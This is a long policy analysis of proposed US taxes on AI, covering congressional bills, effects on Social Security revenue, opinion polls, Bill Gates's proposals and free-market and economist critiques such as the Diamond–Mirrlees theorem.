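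Some members of both parties want to help workers without taxing AI. Republican senators Jim Banks and Jon Husted joined Democrats Maggie Hassan and John Hickenlooper on a bill to improve the tracking of AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. In the House, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a tax credit for companies that train their staff in AI skills. It would cover 30 percent of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Unlike Casar's program, which hires people after they lose their jobs, the credit is meant to keep workers in the jobs they have.

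### Opponents and the White House

The main objection from congressional Republicans is about competition with China. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that if the government taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere" (Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026)). This objection is weaker against a tax on sales than against one on research or on building data centers. If the law taxes whoever sells AI to American customers, a Chinese company selling to them owes the same 3 percent as an American one. But American developers depend more on American customers and would have less money left for research. Rounds could therefore be right that a tax would slow AI down, even if no company moved abroad.

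Republicans don't all agree with him. When Roll Call asked Josh Hawley of Missouri about the push to tax AI companies, he called it "not bad" but didn't endorse a particular tax. He mostly wants working people to have a say in how employers adopt AI and where companies build data centers.

President Trump hasn't been consistent either. In June the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, pointed to reports that he wanted AI companies to "give something back" as a sign of a new bipartisan consensus for taxing them. The phrase could mean a tax, a public stake of the kind Sanders wants, or a voluntary contribution. By September Trump was calling claims of serious harm from AI a "hoax", a view that would remove much of the reason for a program to replace lost jobs. With Republicans controlling both Congress and the White House, even the left-leaning news site Common Dreams considered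 action on these plans a long shot.

Industry leaders have made arguments that help both sides. Casar's press release cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could bring unemployment not seen since the Great Depression, and Amodei wrote in January that the inequality he foresees would justify "a more robust tax policy". But Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10 percent tax on the tokens it uses, more than three times the starting rate in the House bill.

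### How Social Security depends on wages

The day after Gates appeared on CNN, the Hungarian news site Index published Siklós (2026), *Adóztassák meg a robotokat! Harc indult az MI okozta tömeges elbocsátások ellen* ("Tax the robots! A fight has begun against mass layoffs caused by AI"), which described a fierce debate in Washington about AI taxes. The summary above the article attributed to Gates the view that pension systems could collapse without a robot tax.

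That is a stark version of something Gates did propose. He told Ezra Klein that an employer should pay FICA on a robot, TechSpot reported, and about four-fifths of FICA revenue goes to Social Security. The proposals in Congress would spend the revenue on other things. The House bill would put all of it into jobs, training and running the new agency, and Warren, Wyden and Salinas also have uses other than Social Security in mind. The case for AI taxes in Washington is therefore mostly about jobs. Concern about pensions is part of a wider argument about the tax base, which researchers have developed more than legislators have. Ramzanali cites an estimate that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor, while a rough calculation from wages gives two-thirds. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a token tax at the point of sale partly because automation threatens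 to erode the tax base.

Social Security is especially vulnerable to job losses because it pays pensions mostly out of current workers' wages. Payroll contributions supply about nine-tenths of its income, and the rest comes from income tax on some retirees' benefits and from interest on a reserve. When a worker loses her job, her contributions stop, but the retirees they helped support still expect their pensions.

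Social Security was short of money before AI displaced any workers, mainly because Americans are having fewer children and living longer. In their 2025 report, the program's trustees projected that the fund for retirees and survivors would use up its reserve in 2033, after which its income would cover only 77 percent of pensions. After a tax law passed in July 2025 reduced what many retirees pay on their benefits, the program's chief actuary brought the date forward to late 2032. Large-scale displacement would bring it closer still, but "collapse" is too strong a word as long as most people work and pay contributions.

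Even an AI boom that raised total wages might not help Social Security much, because the program collects nothing on pay above a yearly ceiling. If a company cuts a $60,000 job and adds that money to the pay of an engineer who already earns $400,000, its total wages stay the same, but Social Security loses $7,440 a year.

### What a million displaced workers would cost

If AI displaced a million people who earned $60,000 each, and none of them found other work, wages would fall by $60 billion a year. Social Security contributions, at 12.4 percent of wages, would fall by $7.44 billion. A 10 percent levy on $50 billion of AI revenue, roughly OpenAI's annual rate, would raise $5 billion, about two-thirds of the lost contributions. Covering the full loss would take a levy of almost 15 percent. The 3 percent levy in the House bill would raise $1.5 billion, a fifth of the loss, and Congress might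 not send that money to Social Security.

Congress could put AI tax revenue into Social Security. In 2011 and 2012 it cut workers' Social Security contributions by two percentage points and replaced the money from general revenue. But it can't spend the same dollar on both pensions and Casar's jobs, though a job that costs $80,000 and pays $60,000 would return $7,440 to Social Security in contributions, or about nine cents for every dollar spent.

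Only a small part of the $5 billion would probably come from AI that replaces workers. A worker on $60,000 costs her employer $64,590 with the employer's half of the payroll tax. A firm that wants to save money won't pay more than that for AI to replace her, so a 10 percent levy can raise at most $6,459 from her old job, which is less than the $7,440 in lost contributions. The firm would also have little reason to install AI that cost nearly as much as she did. If the AI costs $6,000 a year, the levy raises $600 per worker, or $600 million for a million workers. The other $4.4 billion has to come from AI that replaced none of them, including the subscriptions of students and of programmers who still have their jobs. A levy on AI could help to pay for pensions, but mostly by taxing AI users in general. If Congress exempted the "purely beneficial" uses that Gates wants to spare, it would lose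 some of that revenue.

The calculation may overstate the loss because it assumes that nobody finds another job. If half of the million workers found jobs at $45,000, Social Security would lose $4.65 billion instead of $7.44 billion, and the 10 percent levy would cover it. Displaced workers would also earn smaller pensions, because benefits depend on past wages, and this would reduce Social Security's costs in later decades. In the short run, however, costs would rise because some older workers would claim their pensions early.

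The sum leaves out other losses to the federal budget. A single person with no children who earns $60,000 pays about $5,000 in federal income tax for 2026, and she and her employer pay $1,740 for Medicare. Adding those taxes brings the loss from a million displaced workers who stay out of work to about $14.2 billion a year, before any unemployment benefits. The same $5 billion covers about a third of that.

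Growth in AI sales could make up the difference. At $150 billion a year in sales, the 10 percent levy would raise $15 billion. Other companies' sales would add to the total from the start, although an American tax might not reach OpenAI's sales abroad. But rapid growth in AI sales would probably come with more job losses, so an estimate that triples the revenue shouldn't assume that losses stay at a million.

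The largest omission may be economic growth. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030 under current tax law, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). That is about 15 times the $14.2 billion. They add that the gain could be smaller if more of the new income goes to owners of capital and less to workers, because the law taxes capital more lightly. Ramzanali is also concerned about this shift. The extra income and corporate taxes would also go to the general budget, so the government as a whole could have more money while Social Security ran out of reserves sooner. Congress would have to vote to transfer the money to Social Security.

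The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* warns of a "fiscal illusion", in which a narrow tax on AI persuades people that they have solved a problem that only broader taxes on capital income can fix. The arithmetic supports that warning, at least at the rates now proposed. A levy of a few percent could pay for a useful jobs program but would do little for a pension system already projected to fall 23 percent short.

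### What the polls measure

Advocates of AI taxes say the public agrees with them. Ramzanali cites a survey, published by Project 270 in October, in which 64 percent of registered voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big tech companies. In June, Working Families Power found that 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund help for workers. Ramzanali doesn't give the sample size for either survey.

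These sponsors are not neutral. Working Families Power is part of the same movement as the Working Families Party, which campaigns for higher taxes on corporations and the rich. Impact Research, one of the firms behind the Project 270 survey, works for Democratic candidates. The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter regulation of AI, has collected other polls in a memo titled *Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately*. A campaigning sponsor can still run an honest poll, but it chooses the questions and which results to publish.

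The polls' wording is a bigger problem than who sponsored them. Working Families Power asked about corporations that replace workers, but the House bill mainly taxes companies that sell AI, whether or not their customers replace workers. Project 270's question combined AI with "big tech companies", so someone who dislikes social media could say yes without thinking about AI. Neither result shows how many people would still support the tax if it raised the price of their own subscriptions.

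Evidence that Americans worry about AI and jobs also comes from the Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy. In August 2024, well before the current models, Pew asked 5,410 American adults what AI would do to the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and 64 percent expected fewer. This doesn't show support for a token tax, because someone who expects job losses may still prefer a different remedy.

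### Gates's letter to Congress

Gates published his open letter on December 4, 2026, the day after he spoke at the Axios event. He addressed it to current members of Congress and those taking their seats in January, and set out seven steps for their first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, called it a rare request for specific domestic laws from someone whose political work has mostly concerned his foundation.

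The fourth step of Gates's plan covers taxes and work. He asks Congress to fund retraining and better tracking of job losses, and to consider changing tax law to favor employing people over automation. He also wants lawmakers to decide which kinds of work "should be reserved for humans" (Marsano's *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (2026)). He names teaching as one such job, though earlier he had said only that a human should lead it with help from AI (Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026)).

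Gates concedes that the effect on jobs is still "small relative to the entire labor market", but says it will be too late to act once it is much larger. He wants the government to prepare beforehand because retraining programs and new agencies take years to build. The House bill, by contrast, keeps its tax low until unemployment rises. Gates cites the public jobs of the Great Depression as proof that Washington can act on the necessary scale, and Casar takes the same period as his model. Gates asks for retraining now, while Casar thinks training is of little use unless it leads to jobs.

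*Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (Stan, 2026) lists the other steps, which deal mostly with government and safety. Lawmakers and their staff would use AI in their work, agencies would test it in public services while keeping human help available, and one federal office would direct AI policy. Developers would share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models. Gates also wants federal standards for AI companions that children use, stronger defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, and a ban on releasing sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards. The ban would rule out many open-weight releases, so fewer models would escape a tax on AI sales.

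The letter is less specific about tax than Gates was when he spoke to Klein in September. Congress could favor employment by taxing tokens, making firms deduct the cost of robots over several years, or cutting the payroll tax on employers. A payroll tax cut would be the most direct way to make hiring cheaper. Without the employer's 6.2 percent Social Security tax, a worker earning $60,000 would cost $3,720 less a year. But the tax now pays for pensions, so Congress would have to replace the revenue.

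## The free-market case against AI taxes and reserved jobs

Free-market writers, including the economist Donald Boudreaux and the technology writer Mark Mills, replied to Gates's essay in the last week of August, before he appeared on CNN in October 2026. In the spring and early summer, others had argued against taxing AI. The usual proposal then was a "compute tax", a tax on the computing power that AI runs on. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, was promoting one, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson had called it a sensible way to slow automation.

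Some objections to a compute tax don't apply to a token tax. A company can avoid a tax on chips and data centers by building them in Canada or the Persian Gulf, but it can't easily avoid a tax on AI it sells to Americans. Other objections apply to both, partly because a government might well measure computing power in tokens, as Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* points out.

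Bloomberg's April 2026 editorial, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake*, accepted that many jobs would disappear but still rejected taxes meant to slow the process. Most free-market writers, however, begin by disputing Gates's forecast.

### What earlier automation did to jobs

Free-market writers expect AI to eliminate particular jobs while raising incomes and creating work nobody has yet imagined, as earlier machines did. Mills (2026), in *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, notes that technology cut the labor needed to build a car by a factor of almost four between 1910 and 1930, and the labor needed to make a ton of steel by a factor of seven. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy called full employment in an age of automation the decade's main domestic challenge, but by 1969 unemployment was 3.5 percent.

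Mills also cites the economist David Autor for the claim that 60 percent of job categories from about 1950 have since disappeared, but this reverses the finding. Autor and his colleagues found that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The correct version helps Mills more, because his argument depends on new jobs appearing. But they also found that automation has reduced demand for labor more strongly since about 1980, and that the demand created by other new technologies hasn't increased to match.

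Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that the new jobs arise because automation makes products cheaper, people then spend and invest more, and the resulting growth requires more workers. For example, if an insurer automates its claims office and competition forces it to cut premiums, its customers may spend the savings in restaurants, which then hire cooks. Ostertag works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors rapid adoption of new technology.

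Sometimes the automated industry itself hires more people. The economist James Bessen, who answered Gates's first robot tax proposal in Fortune (2017), has studied weaving. During the nineteenth century, machines replaced 98 percent of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of American weavers grew because people bought far more cloth once it was cheap. In the twentieth century, when most people had all the cloth they wanted, further automation shrank the workforce. Gates himself expects rising demand to soften the losses in programming, but people won't want more insurance claims just because processing them becomes cheaper.

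Gates answers that AI will compete for the new jobs too, so the restaurants may buy robots instead of hiring cooks. We can't settle this from history, because no earlier machine could do most kinds of mental work. Earlier transitions also didn't always go well for the people who lived through them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites 40 years of stagnant wages during the first industrial revolution, which is most of a working life. Wages then rose enormously, so Mills can be right about the long run even if Gates is right about a generation of workers.

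Mills thinks AI has a long way to go before its productivity gains match those in cars and steel. *Smith's Anil Gupta Pushes Back on Bill Gates' AI Job‑Loss Warnings* (University of Maryland's Smith School, 2026) reports that Gupta, a business professor, sees no disruption in the hiring figures and would prefer a four-day week to a token tax if displacement grew. These are good reasons to doubt that the emergency has arrived, but they are weaker evidence about what happens later, because they don't show that the economy can absorb a shock that hasn't hit it yet.

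### Whether workers share the gains

Adam Michel (2026), who directs tax policy studies at the Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth*, a July article for the Washington Post, that better tools raise workers' pay. He writes that labor's share of national income has stayed around 70 percent for almost a century and that real wages have risen by more than 40 percent since the 1990s. In his example, the spreadsheet freed accountants from adding up columns and let them do better-paid analysis. But bookkeeping clerks had done much of the adding, and the United States now has far fewer of them than in 1980.

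The 70 percent figure depends on subtracting depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, before dividing up income. This is reasonable, because money needed to replace worn-out machines isn't available to spend on anything else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes workers' share of business-sector income without subtracting depreciation, and that share has fallen markedly since 2000. Neither figure shows how clerks are doing, because both cover all workers, and a large raise for engineers can hide a loss for everyone else.

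In an earlier article, *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel (2026) cites a review as suggesting that 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That looks like a misplaced decimal point. In the standard textbook model, where capital earns about a third of income, the increase is about 0.3 percent. Investment would still help workers, but a tax that discouraged some of it would reduce their wages much less than Michel's figure implies.

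### Jensen Huang's disagreement with Gates

Jensen Huang, the best-known critic of Gates's plan, is the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In a Fox Business interview about the August essay, he said he loved Gates "but I don't see what he sees" (Pringle, 2026, *'I'm in favor of taxes,' says Nvidia's Jensen Huang*). Huang expects AI to disrupt many jobs but to create more than it destroys, on a scale never seen before. He argues that productive companies earn more, pursue more growth and hire more people. He also expects building data centers and factories to create skilled manual jobs for workers such as electricians and plumbers.

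Huang has said he is "perfectly fine" with taxing the very rich more. But a token tax, unlike a tax on his personal wealth, would hurt Nvidia. If AI cost more, firms would use less of it, and data centers would need fewer chips.

His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but his argument leaves out the case that worries Gates, in which a growing company buys more AI, probably running on Nvidia chips, instead of hiring. Construction jobs are a stronger example because robots can't yet wire a data center. But those jobs last only as long as the building boom, and a finished data center employs few people.

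### A tax on something that firms use

Economists expect a tax on a product to reduce its use. In June, Brian Albrecht (2026) argued in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that reducing AI use is especially harmful because so many industries use AI to make other things. A tax on computing would raise costs in drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection as well as in customer service. He compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who pick coconuts with their bare hands, and thinks it would be better to make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts.

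In August, Pringle recalled a related objection that Robert Seamans of New York University had made to Gates's 2017 proposal. Seamans argued that where robots make workers more productive, a robot tax can reduce hiring as well as investment. He said he was judging by the data available at the time, when firms mostly used industrial robots, so his conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to AI that can do a whole office job.

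A tax on AI can also build up as products pass from firm to firm. Albrecht compares it to a 10 percent tariff on car parts that turns into a 30 percent tax on the finished car. The tax grows like this only if the government charges it again at later stages. If parts make up 60 percent of a car's cost, taxing them once at 10 percent adds 6 percent to the car's cost.

Suppose a developer sells $100 of tokens to a legal software company, which adds $100 of its own work and sells the result to a law firm. If only the developer owes a 10 percent tax, the law firm pays $210. If the software company also owes 10 percent on its sale, the law firm pays $231, and the tax comes to 15.5 percent of the $200 pre-tax price. A single company that did both jobs would charge $220. Taxing both sales would favor large firms that do everything themselves, even if smaller specialists did the work better. Michel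 makes the same criticism of a tax on computing.

Albrecht also warns against the very high rates that a small tax base would need to fund large payments to workers, because the economic loss from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate. By the same rule, though, a 3 percent tax does only about a hundredth of the damage of a 30 percent tax. The starting rates in Greg Casar's House bill would therefore do little harm, but they would also do little to slow automation.

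On revenue, Michel cites an optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and notes that a 100 percent tax on all of it wouldn't cover the federal deficit. That rules out AI as the main source of federal revenue, but taxing it could still fund a smaller program. If the United States could tax the whole amount at 3 percent, it would collect $42 billion, enough for about 525,000 of Casar's jobs at $80,000 each. Michel would still object, because he thinks existing taxes on profits and investment income already capture unusually large gains from AI. In their June 2026 commentary, *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Daniel Bunn and Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation also defend the existing system and reject the idea of an "apocalypse clause" in the tax code.

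### The Diamond–Mirrlees theorem

Albrecht's main theoretical argument comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, both later Nobel laureates, published in 1971. They asked how a government should raise money when it can't charge each person a fixed sum. Any tax it uses will then change people's behavior, for example by making them work less or buy cheaper food. Diamond and Mirrlees proved that, under certain assumptions, the best tax system preserves production efficiency, the state in which an economy could not make more of one good without making less of another. Under those assumptions, a government should not tax the machines that firms buy, even if a small tax on them would spread the harm more widely.

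The proof separates the prices firms face, *p*, from the prices households face, *q*. The difference is the tax, *t*, so *q* = *p* + *t*. Households look only at *q* when deciding what to buy and how much to work. Because the government can choose a separate tax for every good and every kind of work, it can set *q* at any level, whatever *p* is.

Suppose the economy is wasting resources, perhaps because a tax on machines has led firms to use a more expensive method. It could produce a little more with the same resources. The government can then slightly reduce the tax on something that everyone buys, such as food. Every household is better off, and the economy can meet the small change in demand with the extra output. The original policy therefore wasn't the best one available, and the same is true of any policy that leaves production inefficient.

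A tax on sales between firms causes this kind of waste. It raises the price of an input above what the input costs to produce, so the buyer uses too little of it. Economists call such inputs intermediate goods. Examples include the steel a carmaker buys and the AI tokens an insurer buys.

A small example shows the loss. An insurer can process a year's claims with ten clerks who cost $50,000 each, or with four clerks and $270,000 of AI:

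| | Ten clerks | Four clerks and AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clerks | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| AI before tax | $0 | $270,000 |
| Total without a tax | $500,000 | $470,000 |
| Token tax of 15 percent | $0 | $40,500 |
| Total with the tax | $500,000 | $510,500 |

Without the tax, the insurer uses AI and saves $30,000. The tax leads it to keep all ten clerks instead, so the government collects nothing and the economy spends $30,000 more on labor and equipment to process the same claims. Diamond and Mirrlees would let the insurer automate and tax households instead. If the saving reached customers through lower premiums, the government could tax them the full $30,000, leaving them no worse off than before, and give each of the six displaced clerks $5,000.

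A tax below about 11 percent wouldn't change the insurer's choice. At 3 percent, the insurer would still automate and would pay $8,100 in tax. The loss comes from firms for which people and AI cost nearly the same. Those are also the only firms where the tax saves jobs.

### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The $30,000 loss assumes that the six clerks could do equally valuable work elsewhere. If they can't find any other work, employing them takes nothing from other firms, while the AI uses electricity, chips and engineers' time that could have produced something else. Assuming the AI costs $270,000 to run, and leaving aside the value of the clerks' free time, automation makes the economy richer only if the six produce more than $270,000 in other jobs, or $45,000 each. Gates and his critics disagree about whether such jobs will exist. The theorem can't settle that disagreement, because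 its model has no involuntary unemployment.

Diamond and Mirrlees also assumed that the government could tax each kind of work at its own rate. In practice, tax offices mostly see how much people earn, so they charge a clerk and an engineer with the same income the same tax. A government that can't set a lower rate for clerks may be able to help them by making the machines that compete with them more expensive. Economists have used this idea to build models in which a robot tax is optimal.

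The theorem also assumes that markets are competitive and that the government taxes away all pure profit, meaning profit beyond the return needed to attract investment. The federal corporate tax rate is only 21 percent, and a few companies dominate advanced AI and its chips. If some of them can charge far more than their costs, the theorem no longer guarantees that taxing inputs is wrong. Advocates still have to show that a particular tax does more good than harm, and a token tax would raise the price of AI further.

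Albrecht also cites the Chamley–Judd result that a government should not tax capital in the long run, because lower investment eventually reduces wages. The result is less secure than he suggests, since Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed in 2020 that the optimal long-run tax can be positive even in the original models.

The theorem does allow a tax on tokens that people buy for themselves. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, two economists who take displacement seriously, proposed one for Brookings, with an exemption for businesses to stop the tax from building up. Albrecht replies that this would just be a sales tax on consumer AI. It also wouldn't protect clerks, because the insurer that replaced six people would owe nothing on its tokens, while a student would pay tax on her chatbot subscription.

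The theorem combines efficient production with taxes that redistribute what the economy produces. Free-market writers agree on efficient production but differ on redistribution. Ostertag wants more training and better unemployment insurance. Michel would cut income and payroll taxes, reduce government spending, and tax people when they spend their wealth. A lower payroll tax helps a clerk who still has a job, but one who loses it has no wages to tax. Unless she receives some payment, she loses her salary while the insurer's customers gain $30,000.

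### Whether the tax system already favors machines

Gates's case for a tax rests partly on the claim that current law encourages firms to replace people. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimate that the effective tax rate is about 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. Michel thinks the 5 percent figure mostly reflects the timing of deductions. He adds that the combined top rate on corporate profits is about 40 percent, close to the top rate on wages, because companies pay 21 percent and shareholders then pay up to 23.8 percent when they receive dividends or sell at a gain. Many shareholders, including pension funds, don't pay the shareholder tax.

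He accepts that firms pay no payroll tax on machines but denies that this makes them prefer machines. Suppose a clerk's work is worth $53,825 to her employer, who pays her $50,000 and owes $3,825 in payroll tax. If Congress abolished the employer's share, competition for staff would eventually raise her pay to $53,825. She would cost the firm as much as before, so a robot would be no less attractive. The argument is plausible where wages can adjust, though that may take years. It doesn't hold for minimum-wage workers, because their employers can't legally cut their pay to recover the tax.

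Albrecht takes the opposite view on this point. He agrees with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson that a company with 1,000 workers pays more tax than one with the same revenue and 1,000 machines, and recommends fixing this difference before creating a tax on machines. Gates suggested a similar remedy to Congress in December: changing tax law to favor employing people.

Michel also opposes subsidies that benefit the AI industry. He wants to end federal money for chip factories, energy credits for projects that power data centers, and state tax breaks for the data centers themselves. Without those subsidies, AI would probably cost more, and firms would have slightly less reason to replace people with it.

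### Who would choose the protected jobs

In *Bill Gates's Imagination Is Not Reality*, a letter to the Wall Street Journal, Donald Boudreaux (2026) accuses Gates of hubris. He writes that Gates can't imagine how free people will adapt to AI and so assumes that they won't. Boudreaux holds a chair in the study of free-market capitalism at George Mason University. He argues that most of capitalism's institutions came from trial and error among people who knew their own circumstances, and that politicians can't match what such people discover.

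This argument goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that no central authority can collect the knowledge scattered among millions of people. A nursing home manager, unlike a ministry, knows which tasks her residents would happily leave to a robot. She can also try a robot for a month and send it back, but a law that reserves the whole job for people would prevent the trial.

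Gates's 2017 forecast gives Boudreaux some support. Gates was then thinking mainly of warehouse work and driving, so a protected list based on that forecast would have left out programmers and customer support staff, who he now expects to be among the first affected by AI. An official list would also attract lobbying. Doctors and lawyers have strong professional associations and would be better placed to get on it than call-center workers, regardless of who needed protection more.

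The objection is much weaker against a token tax, which doesn't require officials to rank occupations, though they would still have to define what they were taxing. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who runs the center-right American Action Forum, asked, "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Boudreaux also gives governments too little credit for earlier transitions. About 9 percent of American 18-year-olds graduated from high school in 1910, and about half did by 1940, mostly from public schools. Those schools prepared farmers' children for office work. Thousands of towns made their own decisions about the schools, which fits Boudreaux's account, but they paid for them with compulsory taxes.

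### Bastiat's candlemakers

In 1845 the French economist Frédéric Bastiat published a mock petition in which France's candlemakers complained of ruinous competition from the sun, a foreign rival that supplied light at an impossibly low price. They asked for a law requiring everyone to close their windows, shutters and curtains during the day, and promised that the new demand for candles would also enrich cattle farmers, whalers and other suppliers.

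Bastiat was mocking tariffs. The jobs that the petitioners promised were real, but households would have lost free light and spent money on candles that would otherwise have gone to other trades. Free-market critics see the same trade-off in reserved jobs. Oren Etzioni supports a robot tax, but in *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he objects that protecting jobs because workers have nowhere else to go makes services more expensive.

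Suppose a law reserves a job that pays $40,000 a year when a machine could do it for $15,000. Customers then pay $25,000 more than they need to. Without the law, they could use the machine, give the worker the $25,000 and be no worse off. She would be better off if she could earn more than $15,000 elsewhere. But customers have no reason to give her the money, so the government would have to collect it through a tax. If it doesn't, customers get a cheaper service at the worker's expense.

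The candlemakers in Bastiat's 1845 satire had chosen their trade knowing they would compete with the sun. Gates is worried about people who face a new competitor in the middle of their careers, and he has suggested protecting them until they retire. Bastiat's argument still counts against making that protection permanent, because each new generation could choose its work knowing what machines can do.

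### The value of work beyond output

Gates says his critics ignore what work means to people apart from the goods it produces. Economic theory can account for part of this. Someone who enjoys her job will accept lower pay to keep it, which makes her cheaper to employ. But her employer has no reason to consider how losing it would affect her children or her town.

An economist who accepted those wider costs might still prefer to subsidize employment. In the insurer's case, a payment of just over $5,000 a year for each clerk would make the ten-clerk method cheaper. The subsidy would cost taxpayers about $50,000 a year, including $20,000 for four clerks who would have kept their jobs anyway. The 15 percent token tax would save the same six jobs without that expense, but it would also raise costs for a drug company whose AI replaced nobody. The subsidy is the better choice if most AI use, like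 the drug company's, replaces nobody.

The argument over reserved jobs is different when the value lies in dealing with a human being. People still buy candles without any law requiring it, although electric light is cheaper and brighter. A free-market economist would expect patients and parents who want human caregivers to pay for them. Leaving the choice to the market works for a family that can afford the difference and choose for itself. It works less well when an insurer chooses the cheaper service for a dying patient, and it doesn't work for a jury, because the defendant isn't a customer.

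## Critics who expect job loss but prefer other remedies

Oren Etzioni agrees with Gates that AI will displace workers, starting with the young, but thinks most of Gates's remedies would fail. Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, which was funded by Paul Allen, Gates's co-founder at Microsoft. In an August column for GeekWire, Etzioni rejected Gates's proposed institutions and Human Reserved, and accepted a tax on robots but not on tokens.

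The same week, ABC News reported an expert's doubts about the essay in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (Hutchinson, 2026). The expert was again Etzioni, interviewed by phone, so the article adds detail to his argument but not a second opinion.

### Institutions and reserved jobs

Gates says new institutions will take years to build and the world needs to move quickly. Etzioni agrees with both statements and concludes that governments should use existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration can rule on AI in diagnosis, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue fraud that involves AI, and bank regulators can tell lenders not to refuse a mortgage solely on a model's recommendation. These examples support his point about speed, but they concern patients, consumers and borrowers, and none of these regulators has authority over how many people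 a company employs.

Etzioni accepts that some moments need a person, such as telling a patient that an illness is incurable. But reserving elder care jobs for humans assumes there are enough workers to fill them. Home care aides earn a median of only $34,900 a year, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. About a third of these aides are immigrants, so stricter immigration enforcement could reduce their number. In such a market, Etzioni argues, the rule would limit care to families who can outbid everyone else. He notes that Gates's father had good caregivers because someone could pay them.

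Most of those openings arise because aides change occupation or stop working, so the figure may reflect low pay as much as a lack of people. If AI displaced as many workers as Gates expects, some might take care jobs if the pay were better. Etzioni would fund enough aides for the hours that need a person and let machines cover the rest. His example is ElliQ, an AI companion that talks about eight times a day with an 85-year-old woman who lives alone and encourages her to drink fluids and move. Etzioni discloses that he sits on the board of ElliQ's maker, which gives him an interest in keeping care work open to machines.

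### Why he would drop the token tax

Etzioni compares a token tax to a tax on keystrokes, because tokens and keystrokes both measure effort rather than lost jobs. A class that studies calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call center might use relatively few. He adds that the price of AI at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024. He thinks it would be a mistake to tie the safety net to a number that keeps falling.

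The argument about prices is weaker than it looks because revenue also depends on how many tokens people buy, and AI companies' sales have risen sharply while the price of a given level of performance has fallen. Falling prices are a bigger problem for a fixed charge. A tax of $1 per million tokens would have added 5 percent to the 2022 price and more than 1,400 percent to the 2024 price.

The keystroke argument matters only if the tax is meant to save jobs. Irwin and colleagues want a token tax largely to maintain revenue as wages shrink, and a tax can do that without tracking job displacement.

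Etzioni also doubts that governments could collect the tax, because models now run on laptops, on phones and in countries that wouldn't cooperate. He told ABC that taxing American tokens might send customers to Chinese models. A tax on sales wouldn't prevent that if a firm had downloaded the Chinese model.

A robot tax also has a gap, because the AI model in Etzioni's call center isn't a robot. His broader proposal, that Congress tax labor and capital equally, could cover it. He wants the proceeds spent on retraining and on topping up the pay of people who end up in worse-paid jobs.

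### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

In *The future of tax policy*, a January 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They accept a token tax on consumers but advise against a robot tax for now. They want a tax that can fund the government when wages shrink, not one that saves jobs. Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the article.

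Korinek and Lockwood estimate that labor supplies three-quarters of federal tax revenue. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief for the research organization RAND, puts the share at two-thirds, perhaps partly because Korinek and Lockwood seem to include tax on retirement income.

As AI takes over work, more of the national income goes to capital, and taxes on labor can raise less. Irwin and colleagues give the upper limit in Korinek and Lockwood's model as:

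maximum labor tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how much taxable work people give up when the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, labor taxes can raise at most 50 percent of GDP. That maximum falls to 9.5 percent if capital receives nine-tenths, well below the roughly 17 percent the federal government now collects from all taxes.

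Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption in the first stage they describe, because people would then do less of the work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the technical paper behind the article, they prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. With a 25 percent tax on purchases, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance.

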